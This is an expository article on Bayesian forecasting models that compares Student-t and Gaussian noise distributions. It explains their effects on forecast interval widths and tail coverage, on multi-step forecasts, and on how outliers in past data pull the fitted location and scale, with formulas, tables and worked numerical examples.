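# Student-t and Gaussian noise in Bayesian forecasting models: outliers, tail coverage and point accuracy

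## The forecasting model and the two noise distributions

A Bayesian forecasting model gives a probability distribution for a future value, such as next month's inflation rate or tomorrow's electricity demand. The model also assumes a distribution for the noise, the part of each observation that it cannot predict. Most forecasters use a Gaussian (or normal) distribution, the bell curve. A common alternative is the Student-t distribution, which is also symmetric and bell-shaped but gives large errors more probability. The choice makes little difference for ordinary observations, but it affects how much probability the forecast gives to very unusual values and how far one outlier pulls the fitted model.

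### From data to a forecast distribution

The simplest way to write such a model is

y_t = m_t + e_t

where y_t is the value at time t, m_t is the predicted part and e_t is the noise. The predicted part can be a constant, a multiple of last month's value, or a straight line in some other variable. Stan Development Team's *Stan User's Guide*, the manual for a programming language for Bayesian models, opens with the straight line, m = α + βx, and Gaussian noise. It then switches to Student-t noise by changing one line of code. A forecast error, the miss that a forecaster actually observes, is not quite the same thing as the noise. It contains the noise plus whatever the model got wrong about m_t.

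The forecaster does not know the parameters of the model, here α, β and the size of the noise. Call them θ. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is plausible for θ before seeing the data. The data then enter through the likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed series for given parameter values. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, write the rest as two formulas. The first gives the posterior, the updated distribution of the parameters:

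p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ)

The second gives the forecast distribution for the next value:

p(y_{T+1} | data) = ∫ p(y_{T+1} | θ, data) · p(θ | data) dθ

The forecast distribution is the average of the distributions that the model implies for the next value under each possible θ, weighted by the posterior probability of that θ. A computer usually does this by simulation. It draws a few thousand parameter values from the posterior and then one future value for each, and these future values approximate the forecast distribution.

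The noise distribution appears in both the likelihood, where it determines how strongly each past observation influences the parameters, and the distribution of the next value, where it determines how far that value may fall from m. Switching from Gaussian to Student-t noise therefore changes both the fitted model and its forecast, and comparing the two forecasts mixes these effects unless they are separated.

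Uncertainty about the parameters adds to the spread that noise gives a forecast distribution, though often not by much. For a series that varies around a constant mean, with Gaussian noise of known variance σ² and 100 past observations, the forecast variance is σ²(1 + 1/100) under a flat prior, so uncertainty about the mean adds one per cent to the variance. Forecasts more than one step ahead also depend on the steps in between. A forecast for March, for example, depends on the still unknown values for January and February. The usual method is to simulate January, feed the result back into the model as if it were data, simulate February, and so on. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that this method does not require Gaussian noise. It only requires a way to draw from the one-step distribution.

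These calculations leave out uncertainty about the choice of model and about whether the process that generated the past will continue, as the statistician Rob Hyndman points out in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on R-bloggers. Hyndman found that 95% intervals from a standard family of models could cover only 71% to 87% of outcomes, and attributed the shortfall to these omissions. So intervals that are too narrow are not by themselves evidence that the noise has heavy tails.

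A model with Gaussian noise can produce a Student-t forecast distribution when the forecaster does not know the noise variance and averages over it. For a series with constant mean and the usual uninformative prior, the next value follows a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of observations. Its tails are visibly heavier than Gaussian tails when n is 10 but hardly heavier when n is 200. This extra tail weight comes from uncertainty about the variance, so it fades as data accumulate, whereas Student-t noise keeps its heavy tails however long the series grows.

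### The two densities

Let z = (y − m)/σ, the distance of an observation from the centre in units of σ. The densities, as Stan's *Unbounded Continuous Distributions* sets them out, are then

Gaussian: p(y) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−z²/2)

Student-t: p(y) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) · √(νπ) · σ) · (1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which here only makes the total probability equal one. Both distributions have a location m, the centre of symmetry, and a scale σ. The Student-t has a third parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, which sets how heavy the tails are. Small values of ν give heavy tails, and the distribution approaches the Gaussian as ν grows.

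For Gaussian noise, σ is the standard deviation. For Student-t noise, the variance is νσ²/(ν − 2), and only when ν is above 2 (*Background on real and complex elliptically symmetric distributions*, 2025). A Student-t model fitted with σ = 2 and ν = 4 has a noise standard deviation of 2.83, so comparing its σ directly with a Gaussian model's understates its noise.

More generally, the average of |e|^p is finite only for p below ν, as *Adaptive Student's t-distribution with method of moments moving estimator* (2023) derives from the shape of the tail. The mean is therefore finite only for ν above 1, the variance only for ν above 2, and the kurtosis only for ν above 4. Kurtosis measures tail weight using fourth powers. It equals 3 for the Gaussian and 3 + 6/(ν − 4) for the Student-t, according to *Where does the tail start?* (2024).

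| ν | Mean | Standard deviation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the Cauchy distribution) | does not exist | does not exist | does not exist |
| 2 | m | infinite | does not exist |
| 3 | m | 1.73σ | infinite |
| 4 | m | 1.41σ | infinite |
| 5 | m | 1.29σ | 9 |
| 10 | m | 1.12σ | 4 |
| 30 | m | 1.04σ | 3.23 |
| Gaussian | m | σ | 3 |

If ν is 2 or less, the expected squared forecast error is infinite, and the average squared error over past forecasts does not converge as more forecasts are added. If ν is 1 or less, the forecast distribution has no mean, though it still has a median.

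Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, regard a Student-t with ν above 20 as virtually identical to a Gaussian. That is fair for the body of the distribution but less so for the tails. Five scale units from the centre, the Student-t density with ν = 20 is still about 50 times the Gaussian density with the same σ.

The Student-t is heavy-tailed in the sense that its density falls as a power of the distance, in proportion to |z|^(−ν−1), whereas the Gaussian density falls as exp(−z²/2). Between four and eight scale units from the centre, the Gaussian density drops by a factor of about 26 billion, while the Student-t density with ν = 4 drops by a factor of 21. Suppose two monthly series have the same standard deviation, one with Gaussian noise and the other with Student-t noise with ν = 4. An error of more than four standard deviations,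 in either direction, occurs about once in 1,300 years in the Gaussian series and about once in 17 years in the Student-t series.

Both distributions are symmetric, so an error of +10 is as likely as one of −10. This is doubtful for some series, such as unemployment, which can rise sharply in a recession but rarely falls as fast. Smyl and colleagues tried asymmetric noise in preliminary experiments but dropped it because fitting was slower and the results were no better.

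### Two families of forecasting model

Much of the evidence on noise comes from two kinds of model, which differ in how they build m_t. A vector autoregression, or VAR, forecasts several series jointly from their own recent values. In a VAR for inflation, output and interest rates, each series depends on the last few values of all three, plus noise that may be correlated across the series. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) and *MACROCAST* (2026) both write the model with Gaussian noise, the standard form. With N series and p past values of each, every equation has Np + 1 coefficients, so 20 series and six months of history mean 121 per equation. Bayesian forecasters handle this large number of coefficients with a prior that pulls them towards simple values.

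Exponential smoothing usually handles one series at a time. It keeps an estimate of the current level and corrects it after each observation by a fraction α of the latest forecast error, l_t = l_{t−1} + α(y_t − l_{t−1}). Extended versions update estimates of trend and season in the same way. Classical versions assume Gaussian noise, while Smyl and colleagues use Student-t noise and estimate its degrees of freedom ν along with the other parameters.

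### Where large errors come from

Suppose a model predicts that a town's electricity demand will be 100 units, its errors are usually around 2, and the recorded figure is 130. This figure is an outlier, an observation far from the model's prediction relative to the usual size of its errors. It has at least four possible explanations.

- A clerk typed 130 instead of 103. This is a recording mistake, and demand was never unusual.
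- A record cold spell pushed demand up for one month. The shock was genuine, but demand is back near 100 the month after.
- A smelter opened in the town. Demand stays near 130, and what looked like an outlier was a level shift.
- A fuel crisis began, and the next months bring 85, 118 and 92. The series has entered a spell of high volatility.

The typing mistake holds no information about future demand, so the forecaster should correct or ignore it. The cold spell shows that such months occur, so it should affect the tails of the forecast but not its centre. After the smelter opens, the centre has to move. In the fuel crisis, the forecasts for the coming months should widen, then narrow again later.

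Basic Student-t noise, drawn independently each month, matches the cold spell best. It describes isolated large errors that occur at unpredictable times and don't help predict the size of the next one. A Student-t model may still handle a typing mistake reasonably well, because it gives less weight to extreme observations. But it has no mechanism for a lasting change of level, and persistent volatility needs a scale that changes over time.

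The effect of an outlier also depends on how it enters the series. *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) distinguishes an additive outlier, which changes only one observation, from an innovational outlier, which enters through the noise and affects later values through the model. Suppose each value in a series is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise. An innovational outlier of 10 raises the following values by 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on. After an additive outlier of 10, the series returns to normal at once, but the next forecast uses the corrupted value and is 8 too high, so one bad observation causes two large errors. Student-t noise in this model generates innovational outliers. A typing mistake is an additive outlier, so it violates the model's assumptions even when its size is plausible for a heavy-tailed distribution. A mistake also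 can't be distinguished from a brief real event using the data alone. *Outliers in INAR(1) models* (2009) interprets an additive outlier as either a measurement error or an impulse from some outside cause.

Chen and Liu also show that an outlier's type is hardest to identify when it has just occurred, which is when a forecaster most needs to know it. They compare these two types with a level shift and a temporary change that dies away gradually. If the outlier is the last observation in the series, its estimated effect equals the latest error under all four types, so no calculation on the series can tell them apart until more data arrive. Even then the type may remain uncertain, because *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (2026) notes that several outlier processes can always generate the same contaminated series. Outside knowledge, such as from a phone call to the clerk, often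 identifies the type faster than a better model would.

Tsay (1988), in *Outliers, level shifts, and variance changes in time series*, described all three as common in applied work and often ignored. Researchers fitted models to 60 of the US Census Bureau's monthly series for the bureau's report *Outliers in Time Series* and identified outliers in 44.

### The choices a forecaster faces

The first question is whether the series needs heavy-tailed noise. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, asks forecasters who assume normality to check it. The natural way to do this is to examine the errors of a Gaussian model, counting those that are far too large and noting whether they occur alone, in clusters, or at the start of a new level. If isolated large errors remain after the forecaster has corrected the obvious mistakes, Student-t noise is a reasonable candidate.

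The forecaster can fix the degrees of freedom, ν, in advance, as the example in the Stan guide does, or estimate it, as Smyl and colleagues do. Estimating ν from a short series may be difficult, because information about it comes largely from extreme observations, and the series may contain very few of them.

These decisions determine how the model is fitted. Martin and colleagues explain that exact formulas for the forecast distribution exist mainly for a narrow class of likelihoods with convenient priors. That class includes Gaussian noise but not Student-t noise, which helps explain why the Gaussian became the default. Simulation has removed most of that obstacle, though it takes more computing time.

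The last step is to test the model on outcomes not used to fit it. The forecaster needs to check separately whether extreme outcomes occur about as often as the forecasts implied and whether the point forecasts became more accurate, because a model can improve in one respect but not the other.

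## How Student-t noise changes the width of forecast intervals

Switching from Gaussian to Student-t noise usually widens forecast intervals at very high levels, such as 99%, but often narrows them at 50% or 80%, because a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance also puts more probability near its centre. The result depends on whether the two models have the same scale σ, have the same variance, or are fitted to the same data.

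The intervals here are all symmetric about the location m. The half-width, the distance from m to either end, is 1.96σ for Gaussian noise at the 95% level. In the first comparisons, the parameters are treated as known, so only the shape of the noise differs.

### The same scale

At equal scale, heavier tails widen the forecast interval at every coverage level. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) states that, at a fixed scale, the probability that a Student-t variable exceeds any given positive value rises as the degrees of freedom ν fall. The Gaussian is the limit for large ν, so it has the narrowest intervals. With ν = 4, the 50% half-width is 0.74σ, compared with 0.67σ for the Gaussian, and the 99% half-width is 4.60σ, compared with 2.58σ.

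The gap between Student-t and Gaussian interval widths is smaller when ν is larger. *Non-Gaussian Error Distribution of 7Li Abundance Measurements* (2014), an astronomy paper, gives half-widths for ν = 8. For an interval containing about 68% of outcomes, the half-width is 1.1σ with the Student-t and 1.0σ with the Gaussian. For about 95%, the half-widths are 2.4σ and 2.0σ.

This comparison applies to a forecaster who changes the noise distribution but keeps the old σ. With ν = 4, that raises the noise's standard deviation by 41%, usually without good reason. When a model estimates σ from data with some large errors, the estimate is normally smaller under Student-t noise than under Gaussian noise, because the Student-t's heavier tails already account for those errors. Comparing the distributions at the same overall spread is therefore more informative.

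### The same variance

For Student-t noise to have standard deviation s, its scale must be

σ = s · √((ν − 2)/ν)

*Robust Regression*, an online chapter on Bayesian regression, builds this rescaling into the model, so that changing ν leaves the variance alone. With ν = 4 the scale is 0.71s. The half-widths, in standard deviations, are then:

| Level | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 4 | Student-t compared with Gaussian |
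|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.52 | 22% narrower |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.08 | 15% narrower |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.51 | 8% narrower |
| 95% | 1.96 | 1.96 | equal |
| 98% | 2.33 | 2.65 | 14% wider |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.26 | 26% wider |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 6.09 | 85% wider |

*Basic Concepts in Risk Management*, a set of online course notes, makes the same comparison for daily losses on a shareholding worth 10,000. The loss exceeds 208 on 5% of days under the Gaussian model. Under the Student-t model with the same variance, that threshold is 191, so the shareholding looks safer by this measure. But the threshold for the worst 0.5% of days is higher under the Student-t model, at 412 compared with 326 under the Gaussian.

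*Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) quotes a 1988 description by Balanda and MacGillivray, in which kurtosis measures the movement of probability from the "shoulders" of a distribution into its centre and tails. When a Student-t distribution with ν = 4 is compared with a Gaussian of equal variance, the shoulders run from about 0.67 to 2.62 standard deviations on either side of the centre, where the Student-t density is lower. They hold 49% of the Gaussian's probability but only 37% of the Student-t's. Of the 12 percentage points of difference, nearly 11 move to the centre and little more than one goes to the tails. The Student-t model therefore differs mainly in predicting more very small errors.

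The narrower middle also occurs at values of ν other than 4. Sun, Hu and Sun (2023) proved in *Variation comparison between infinitely divisible distributions and the normal distribution* that for every whole number ν from 3 upwards, a Student-t variable is more likely than a Gaussian one to fall within one standard deviation of its mean. The probability is 82% for ν = 3, 77% for ν = 4 and 71% for ν = 10, compared with 68.27% for the Gaussian.

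Student-t and Gaussian noise give 95% intervals of nearly the same width. The half-width is 1.96 standard deviations for the Gaussian and for ν = 4, 1.99 for both ν = 5 and ν = 10, and 1.97 for ν = 30. A forecaster who publishes only 95% intervals could therefore change the noise distribution without readers noticing. But the forecasts can still differ a great deal in what they imply about outcomes outside the interval. Based on the figures in the course notes, the average outcome above the upper end is 2.82 standard deviations from the centre for the Student-t and 2.34 for the Gaussian. The probability of a monthly error of more than four standard deviations is about 0.48% for the Student-t and 0.006% for the Gaussian, which corresponds to the frequencies described earlier of once in 17 years and once in 1,300 years.

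At a fixed variance, lowering ν further can narrow even a 98% interval. A post on R-bloggers (2013) plots value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a given small probability, for returns with a standard deviation of 1. At a probability of 1%, value at risk is smaller for ν = 3 than for ν = 4. The corresponding 98% half-widths are 2.62 and 2.65. As ν approaches 2 at a fixed variance, σ must shrink towards zero, so the interval at any given level eventually shrinks too. Nearly all the variance then comes from rare outcomes outside the interval. Comparing intervals at equal variance is therefore sensible for ν = 4 or 10 but misleading for ν = 2.1.

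### An example with occasional large shocks

In practice, a forecaster fits both models to the same series, and their scales and variances can both differ. Suppose each month's noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in 95% of months and 5 in the other 5%, chosen at random. The overall variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2, so the standard deviation is 1.48. Given a long history, a Gaussian model will estimate this standard deviation almost exactly.

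The table compares that Gaussian with a Student-t with ν = 3 and σ = 0.95, values chosen for illustration rather than as the best fit. The second column gives the half-width that would produce exactly the nominal coverage.

| Level | Half-width needed | Gaussian half-width | Gaussian coverage | Student-t half-width | Student-t coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 65.7% | 0.73 | 51.2% |
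| 80% | 1.37 | 1.90 | 91.0% | 1.56 | 84.8% |
| 95% | 2.35 | 2.91 | 96.8% | 3.02 | 97.0% |
| 99% | 6.41 | 3.82 | 97.8% | 5.55 | 98.7% |
| 99.9% | 11.63 | 4.88 | 98.4% | 12.28 | 99.9% |

The Gaussian intervals are too wide at moderate levels and too narrow at extreme ones. Rare shocks have raised the standard deviation from 1 to 1.48, so the 80% interval is much wider than it needs to be in ordinary months. The 99% interval is still too narrow to allow for the shocks. Outcomes fall outside it 2.2% of the time, more than twice the intended 1%, and they fall outside the 99.9% interval 16 times as often as they should.

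*Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (2025), which compares noise distributions in neural networks, describes the same inflation. It reports that a Gaussian model keeps its nominal coverage on data with extreme values only by making its intervals needlessly wide. Here the Gaussian intervals are also too wide at 50% and 80%, but coverage at 99% still falls short despite the larger variance.

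Student-t noise helps most in the center and far tails of the forecast distribution. Its 80% interval is 18% narrower than the Gaussian one, and its coverage is closer to 80%. At the 99% level, it reduces the miss rate from 2.2% to 1.3%, which is still above the intended 1%.

Student-t noise does not improve the 95% interval. Both models' intervals cover about 97% of outcomes, and the Student-t interval is slightly wider. Errors between 2 and 4 in size occur in about 6% of months, but the Student-t gives them a probability of about 10%. Its density falls smoothly from the centre to the tails, whereas the actual noise has a narrow Gaussian centre and rare, widely spread shocks. A forecaster who tested only the 95% intervals would see almost no difference between the models and might wrongly conclude that the choice of noise doesn't matter. Coverage on real forecasts also depends on how well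 the model predicts m_t, which this example leaves out.

These coverage figures are averages over ordinary months and shock months. The Gaussian 80% interval covers 94% of outcomes in ordinary months and 30% in shock months. The Student-t 80% interval covers 88% and 24%, respectively. Neither model can widen its interval in time for a shock, because the shocks in this example arrive without warning.

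A short history makes these problems worse. There is a 36% chance that 20 months of data contain no shock, and a Gaussian model would then estimate a standard deviation of about 1. Its 99% interval would cover only 96.0% of future outcomes. The same 20 months would contain little evidence of heavy tails, so the width of a Student-t model's extreme intervals would depend largely on the prior for ν, or on the value of ν if it is fixed in advance.

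### Unknown variance in a Gaussian model

Like the constant-mean model described earlier, a Gaussian regression with unknown variance has a Student-t forecast distribution, but this does not mean that it allows for outliers. A small number of degrees of freedom in this distribution reflects a shortage of data, not how often shocks occur. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to statistics for physicists, likewise treats estimating a width from a few observations and modelling data with additional large deviations as separate uses of the Student-t.

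Consider a regression with n observations and k coefficients, including the constant. If σ were known, the forecast distribution would be Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + c), where c accounts for uncertainty about the coefficients. In practice the forecaster has only an estimate, s², which is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − k. Under the usual uninformative prior, the posterior of σ² is such that

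(n − k)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − k degrees of freedom.

Averaging the Gaussian forecast over this posterior mixes narrow and wide bell curves. Banerjee shows in *Bayesian Linear Model* that the result is a Student-t with n − k degrees of freedom and scale s√(1 + c). The constant-mean model is the case k = 1, which gives n − 1 degrees of freedom. The textbook section *Linear regression* derives the matching result for the coefficients, whose posterior changes from normal to Student-t once the calculation includes uncertainty about the variance.

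The half-widths, in units of s√(1 + c), show how quickly the extra width fades:

| n − k | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.57 | 4.03 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.63 |
| 200 | 1.97 | 2.60 |
| Gaussian limit | 1.96 | 2.58 |

With 200 residual degrees of freedom, the 99% interval is only about 1% wider than the Gaussian one. In the example with occasional shocks, it would have to be 68% wider to reach 99% coverage. A longer history makes the shortfall worse, because it removes the extra width while the shocks remain just as frequent.

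The n − k degrees of freedom also depend on the prior. Banerjee uses an inverse gamma prior for σ², a standard choice that keeps the formulas exact. Its parameter a measures how informative the prior is. The forecast distribution then has n + 2a degrees of freedom, regardless of the number of coefficients. The uninformative prior corresponds to a = −k/2, which gives n − k. So a large VAR with an informative prior of this kind does not lose one degree of freedom per coefficient.

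Uncertainty about σ does not change the centre of the forecast. Under the uninformative prior, the centre is still the least-squares prediction, which a single large outlier can strongly influence. The Student-t shape of a Gaussian model's forecast therefore gives no protection against outliers in past data.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

A forecast for next December, made this December, has to allow for twelve months of noise. In a stationary ARMA model, which builds each value from past values and past noise, the error of a forecast h steps ahead is a weighted sum of independent noise terms. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) sets out this decomposition, which for a forecast made at time T is

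error = e_{T+h} + w_1·e_{T+h−1} + … + w_{h−1}·e_{T+1}

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms with finite variance is close to Gaussian near its centre. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3, gives a rough measure of how fast the sum approaches a Gaussian. *Theory of Financial Risk* shows that when h terms have equal weights, the excess kurtosis of their sum is that of a single term divided by h. This applies to a yearly total of independent monthly values, or to a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus noise. With ν = 5, excess kurtosis falls from 6 for one month to 0.5 for twelve.

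The rule requires ν above 4, because an infinite kurtosis stays infinite however many months are added. The middle of the distribution still approaches a Gaussian as months are added if ν is above 2.

Unequal weights slow the approach. The excess kurtosis of a single term is then multiplied by

(1 + w_1⁴ + … + w_{h−1}⁴) / (1 + w_1² + … + w_{h−1}²)²

If each monthly value is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, the noise terms in the forecast error have weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, starting from the most recent. The factor multiplying the noise's excess kurtosis is 0.22 at twelve months, compared with 0.08 under equal weights. It hardly falls at longer horizons because noise from the early months has mostly died away, so the forecast error behaves like a sum of four or five equally weighted terms. With Student-t noise at ν = 5, the forecast error still has an excess kurtosis of 1.3 a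 year ahead.

For independent Student-t noise, the chance that a sum of h terms exceeds a very large value is about h times the chance that a single term does, because an extreme total most likely comes from one extreme month. The far tail of the sum therefore falls with the same power as the tail of each term. *Asymptotic expansions for infinite weighted convolutions of heavy tail distributions and applications* gives the equivalent result for stationary linear processes, including ARMA models. *Tails of probability density for sums of random independent variables* shows that the extreme tail of a finite sum is Gaussian only if every term is Gaussian.

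*Theory of Financial Risk* derives the boundary between the Gaussian middle and the power-law tails for a sum of h terms when ν = 3. The boundary lies at roughly √(h·log h) standard deviations of a single term. It grows only as √(log h) in standard deviations of the sum, so even with a million terms the Gaussian approximation holds only to about three or four standard deviations. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls this pace "excruciatingly slow". A forecast that sums 12 or 24 months has far too few terms for the tails to stop mattering.

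If monthly noise is Student-t with ν = 4, a single month has about a 1 in 950 chance of an error larger than six standard deviations. For a twelve-month total, the chance of an error larger than six standard deviations of the total is roughly 1 in 10,000. With Gaussian noise, both probabilities are about 1 in 500 million.

The example with occasional shocks shows a similar split at ordinary levels. The table gives the coverage of the Gaussian model with the correct variance, for one month and for the twelve-month total.

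| Level | One month | Twelve-month total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91.0% | 82.8% |
| 95% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| 99% | 97.8% | 97.9% |

Over a year, the 80% interval becomes nearly right, but the 99% interval hardly improves. This noise has no power-law tail, since both of its components are Gaussian, but a year with two or three shocks is still far more variable than the average year. Gaussian noise would therefore work well here for someone who only needs 80% intervals for annual totals, but not for a planner concerned with the worst year in a hundred.

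Multiplying a one-month interval by √h is therefore unreliable with Student-t noise, even when the weights are equal, because the standard deviation scales correctly but the shape of the distribution changes. With ν = 4, the method makes the 99% interval for a yearly total too wide and the 80% interval too narrow. *On the Basel Liquidity Formula for Elliptical Distributions* (2018) finds that a related rule, which banks use to combine risks over time, is conservative for a popular family of heavy-tailed distributions because of the same central limit effect.

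The √h rule usually has no simple replacement, because a sum of independent Student-t variables is not Student-t. Forecasters instead simulate many future paths and read the interval from the results. Estimating the extreme ends takes many paths. With 4,000, only about two fall beyond each end of a 99.9% interval, so its estimated width would change noticeably from one run to the next.

The simulation also has to treat uncertainty about σ differently from Student-t noise. If a Gaussian model underestimates σ, it does so for every month of the forecast, so the error doesn't average out. *Elliptical invariance of distributions of the power type* shows that a weighted sum of Student-t variables that share the same unknown scale is also Student-t, with the same degrees of freedom. So if σ is the only unknown parameter, the forecast for a yearly total has the same degrees of freedom as the forecast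 for one month. The simulation should therefore draw σ once for each path and keep it for all h months, while drawing new noise every month. Drawing a new σ each month would average away much of the uncertainty about it and make the extreme intervals too narrow at long horizons.

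## What an outlier does to the fitted model

An outlier in past data can distort a forecast even if nothing like it happens again, because forecasters estimate the model's parameters from those data. With Gaussian noise, an outlier's pull on the estimated location grows in proportion to its distance. With Student-t noise, the pull grows up to a certain distance and then falls towards zero. Student-t noise protects the estimate of the scale σ less than it protects the estimate of the location. In a time series, a recent outlier can also shift the forecast directly, because the forecast starts from the latest observations.

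### The weight of an observation

Take a series that varies around a constant location m, with σ and ν fixed and a flat prior. The peak of the posterior is then the value of m that maximises the sum of the observations' log densities. Let r = (y − m)/σ be the standardised residual. Apart from constants, the Student-t log density of one observation is

−((ν+1)/2) · log(1 + r²/ν)

Its derivative with respect to m measures how hard the observation pulls the estimate:

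(1/σ) · (ν+1)r/(ν+r²) = w·r/σ, where w = (ν+1)/(ν+r²)

With r = (y − m)/σ, the Gaussian log density is −r²/2 plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to m is r/σ, so every observation has a weight of 1. At the peak of the posterior the derivatives sum to zero, which makes the estimate a weighted average, m = Σwy/Σw. Under Student-t noise the weights depend on m, so a computer recalculates the weights and the average in turn until m settles.

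The slope of w·r is (ν+1)(ν−r²)/(ν+r²)². It is zero at r = √ν, where the pull peaks at (ν+1)/(2√ν). Beyond that point the pull declines roughly as (ν+1)/r. For ν = 4:

| Standardised residual r | Weight w | Student-t pull w·r | Gaussian pull r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.48 | 10 |
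| 20 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 20 |

With Student-t noise, an observation 20 scale units from the prediction pulls on the fit less than one that is a single unit away. Observations about two units away have the most influence, and most people would not call these outliers.

A larger ν moves the peak outwards, to 3 for ν = 9 and 5.5 for ν = 30. In *Outliers and Robust Regression*, a lecture at Duke University, Clyde (2023) suggests ν = 8 or 9 on this basis, so that the pull starts to decline at about three scale units. Clyde also points out that an observation beyond √ν contributes negative information, making the location less certain. In the scale-mixture form of the model, which many fitting methods use, the weight w is also the expected precision of an observation relative to 1/σ².

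### An example with five observations

Suppose the data are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30, with σ = 1, ν = 4 and a flat prior. The Gaussian estimate is the mean, 14, and its 95% posterior interval, 13.1 to 14.9, contains none of the five observations. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) describes this effect of light tails, where the posterior concentrates on a compromise that no source of information supports.

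The Student-t calculation can start from the same value, 14. The first round gives these weights:

| Observation | r | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −5 | 0.172 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.250 |
| 10 | −4 | 0.250 |
| 11 | −3 | 0.385 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.019 |

The weighted average is 11.36/1.076 = 10.55. The next rounds give 10.16, 10.08 and 10.07, where the estimate settles. By then the outlier has a weight of 0.012 and the other observations have weights of about 1 or more. Without the observation of 30, the estimate would be exactly 10, so the outlier moves it by only 0.07.

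The posterior also has a second peak, at about 28.9. Near 30 the outlier fits well, and the other four observations are so far away that their combined pull is only about 1. If the calculation starts at 30, it moves to 29.2 in the first round and then settles at 28.9. The density there is about 200 trillion times lower than at the main peak, so the second peak has no practical effect on the posterior. But an algorithm that climbs to the nearest peak could stop at the second one, and a simulation that starts there could stay for a long time.

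The second peak matters in other data, such as 10, 10, 30 and 30, where the two peaks are equally high and the posterior mean of 20 lies between them in a region of very low density. A forecaster should therefore run the fit from several starting points and look at the whole posterior as well as its mean.

### What happens as an outlier moves away

The example shows one outlier at one distance. Statisticians study the general case under the name "resolution of conflict", where the conflict is between an outlier and the other data, or between the data and the prior. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of this work. In normal models, the posterior is typically a compromise between the conflicting sources. In heavy-tailed models, the posterior tends to move towards one source as the conflict grows, and the other source loses some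 or all of its influence.

O'Hagan (1979), in *On outlier rejection phenomena in Bayes inference*, studied a location model with known scale. According to *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020), O'Hagan found that the posterior automatically ignores a heavy-tailed observation that lies far enough from the group. West (1984) extended the approach to regression with noise from a family that includes the Student-t. West called an outlier "accommodated" if, as it moves to infinity, the posterior converges to the posterior computed without it. *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2016) adopts this definition for "whole robustness".

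Student-t noise meets this standard when σ is known but not when the model has to estimate σ. For an observation y far from m, the Student-t density is approximately proportional to

σ^ν · |y|^(−(ν+1))

The location m has dropped out, so the outlier no longer contains information about it. But the factor σ^ν remains, and it favours larger values of σ. Gagnon and Hayashi (2023), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, proved that this carries over to the whole posterior. Let β stand for all the regression coefficients, x_i for the explanatory variables of observation i, and f for the standard Student-t density. As k outliers move to infinity, the posterior approaches

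p(β, σ | data) ∝ p(β, σ) · σ^(kν) · ∏ (1/σ) f((y_i − x_i′β)/σ)

where the product covers only the ordinary observations. Everything about the outliers has disappeared except the factor σ^(kν). Robustness is therefore only partial. The posterior shifts towards larger σ, which widens the forecast intervals and also makes the coefficients less certain.

Gagnon and Hayashi measured the second effect on 20 simulated points along a straight line, with the last point moved to infinity. The table gives the posterior standard deviation of the slope:

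| ν | With the infinitely distant outlier | Without that observation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.040 | 80% |

The slope estimate hardly differs between the two columns. With ν = 10, the outlier has almost no influence on the slope, but the slope's standard deviation is still 80% higher.

By the same formula, each ordinary observation contributes a factor of 1/σ and each outlier a factor of σ^ν, so with ν = 4 one outlier offsets four ordinary observations. In large samples the model breaks down when the share of outliers reaches about 1/(ν+1), which is 20% for ν = 4 and 9% for ν = 10. Gagnon (2025) tested this limit in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* by moving several of 20 points at once. With ν = 10 and three outliers, a share of 15%, the slope estimate rose much as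 it did under Gaussian noise.

The five-number example lies exactly on the limit for ν = 4. If σ is also estimated by maximum likelihood, the location is still only 10.4, but the outlier raises σ from 0.61 to 2.85. Moving the outlier from 30 to 1,000 leaves the location at about 10.4 and raises σ to about 20. The second peak also disappears, because a larger σ allows a single location to account for all five observations.

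If an outlier is a typing mistake, the rise in σ it causes only makes the forecasts worse. After a real shock, the forecast should allow for another one, but a larger σ widens the intervals at every coverage level. A lower ν would put more of the extra probability in the tails, which is one reason to estimate ν when the data allow it.

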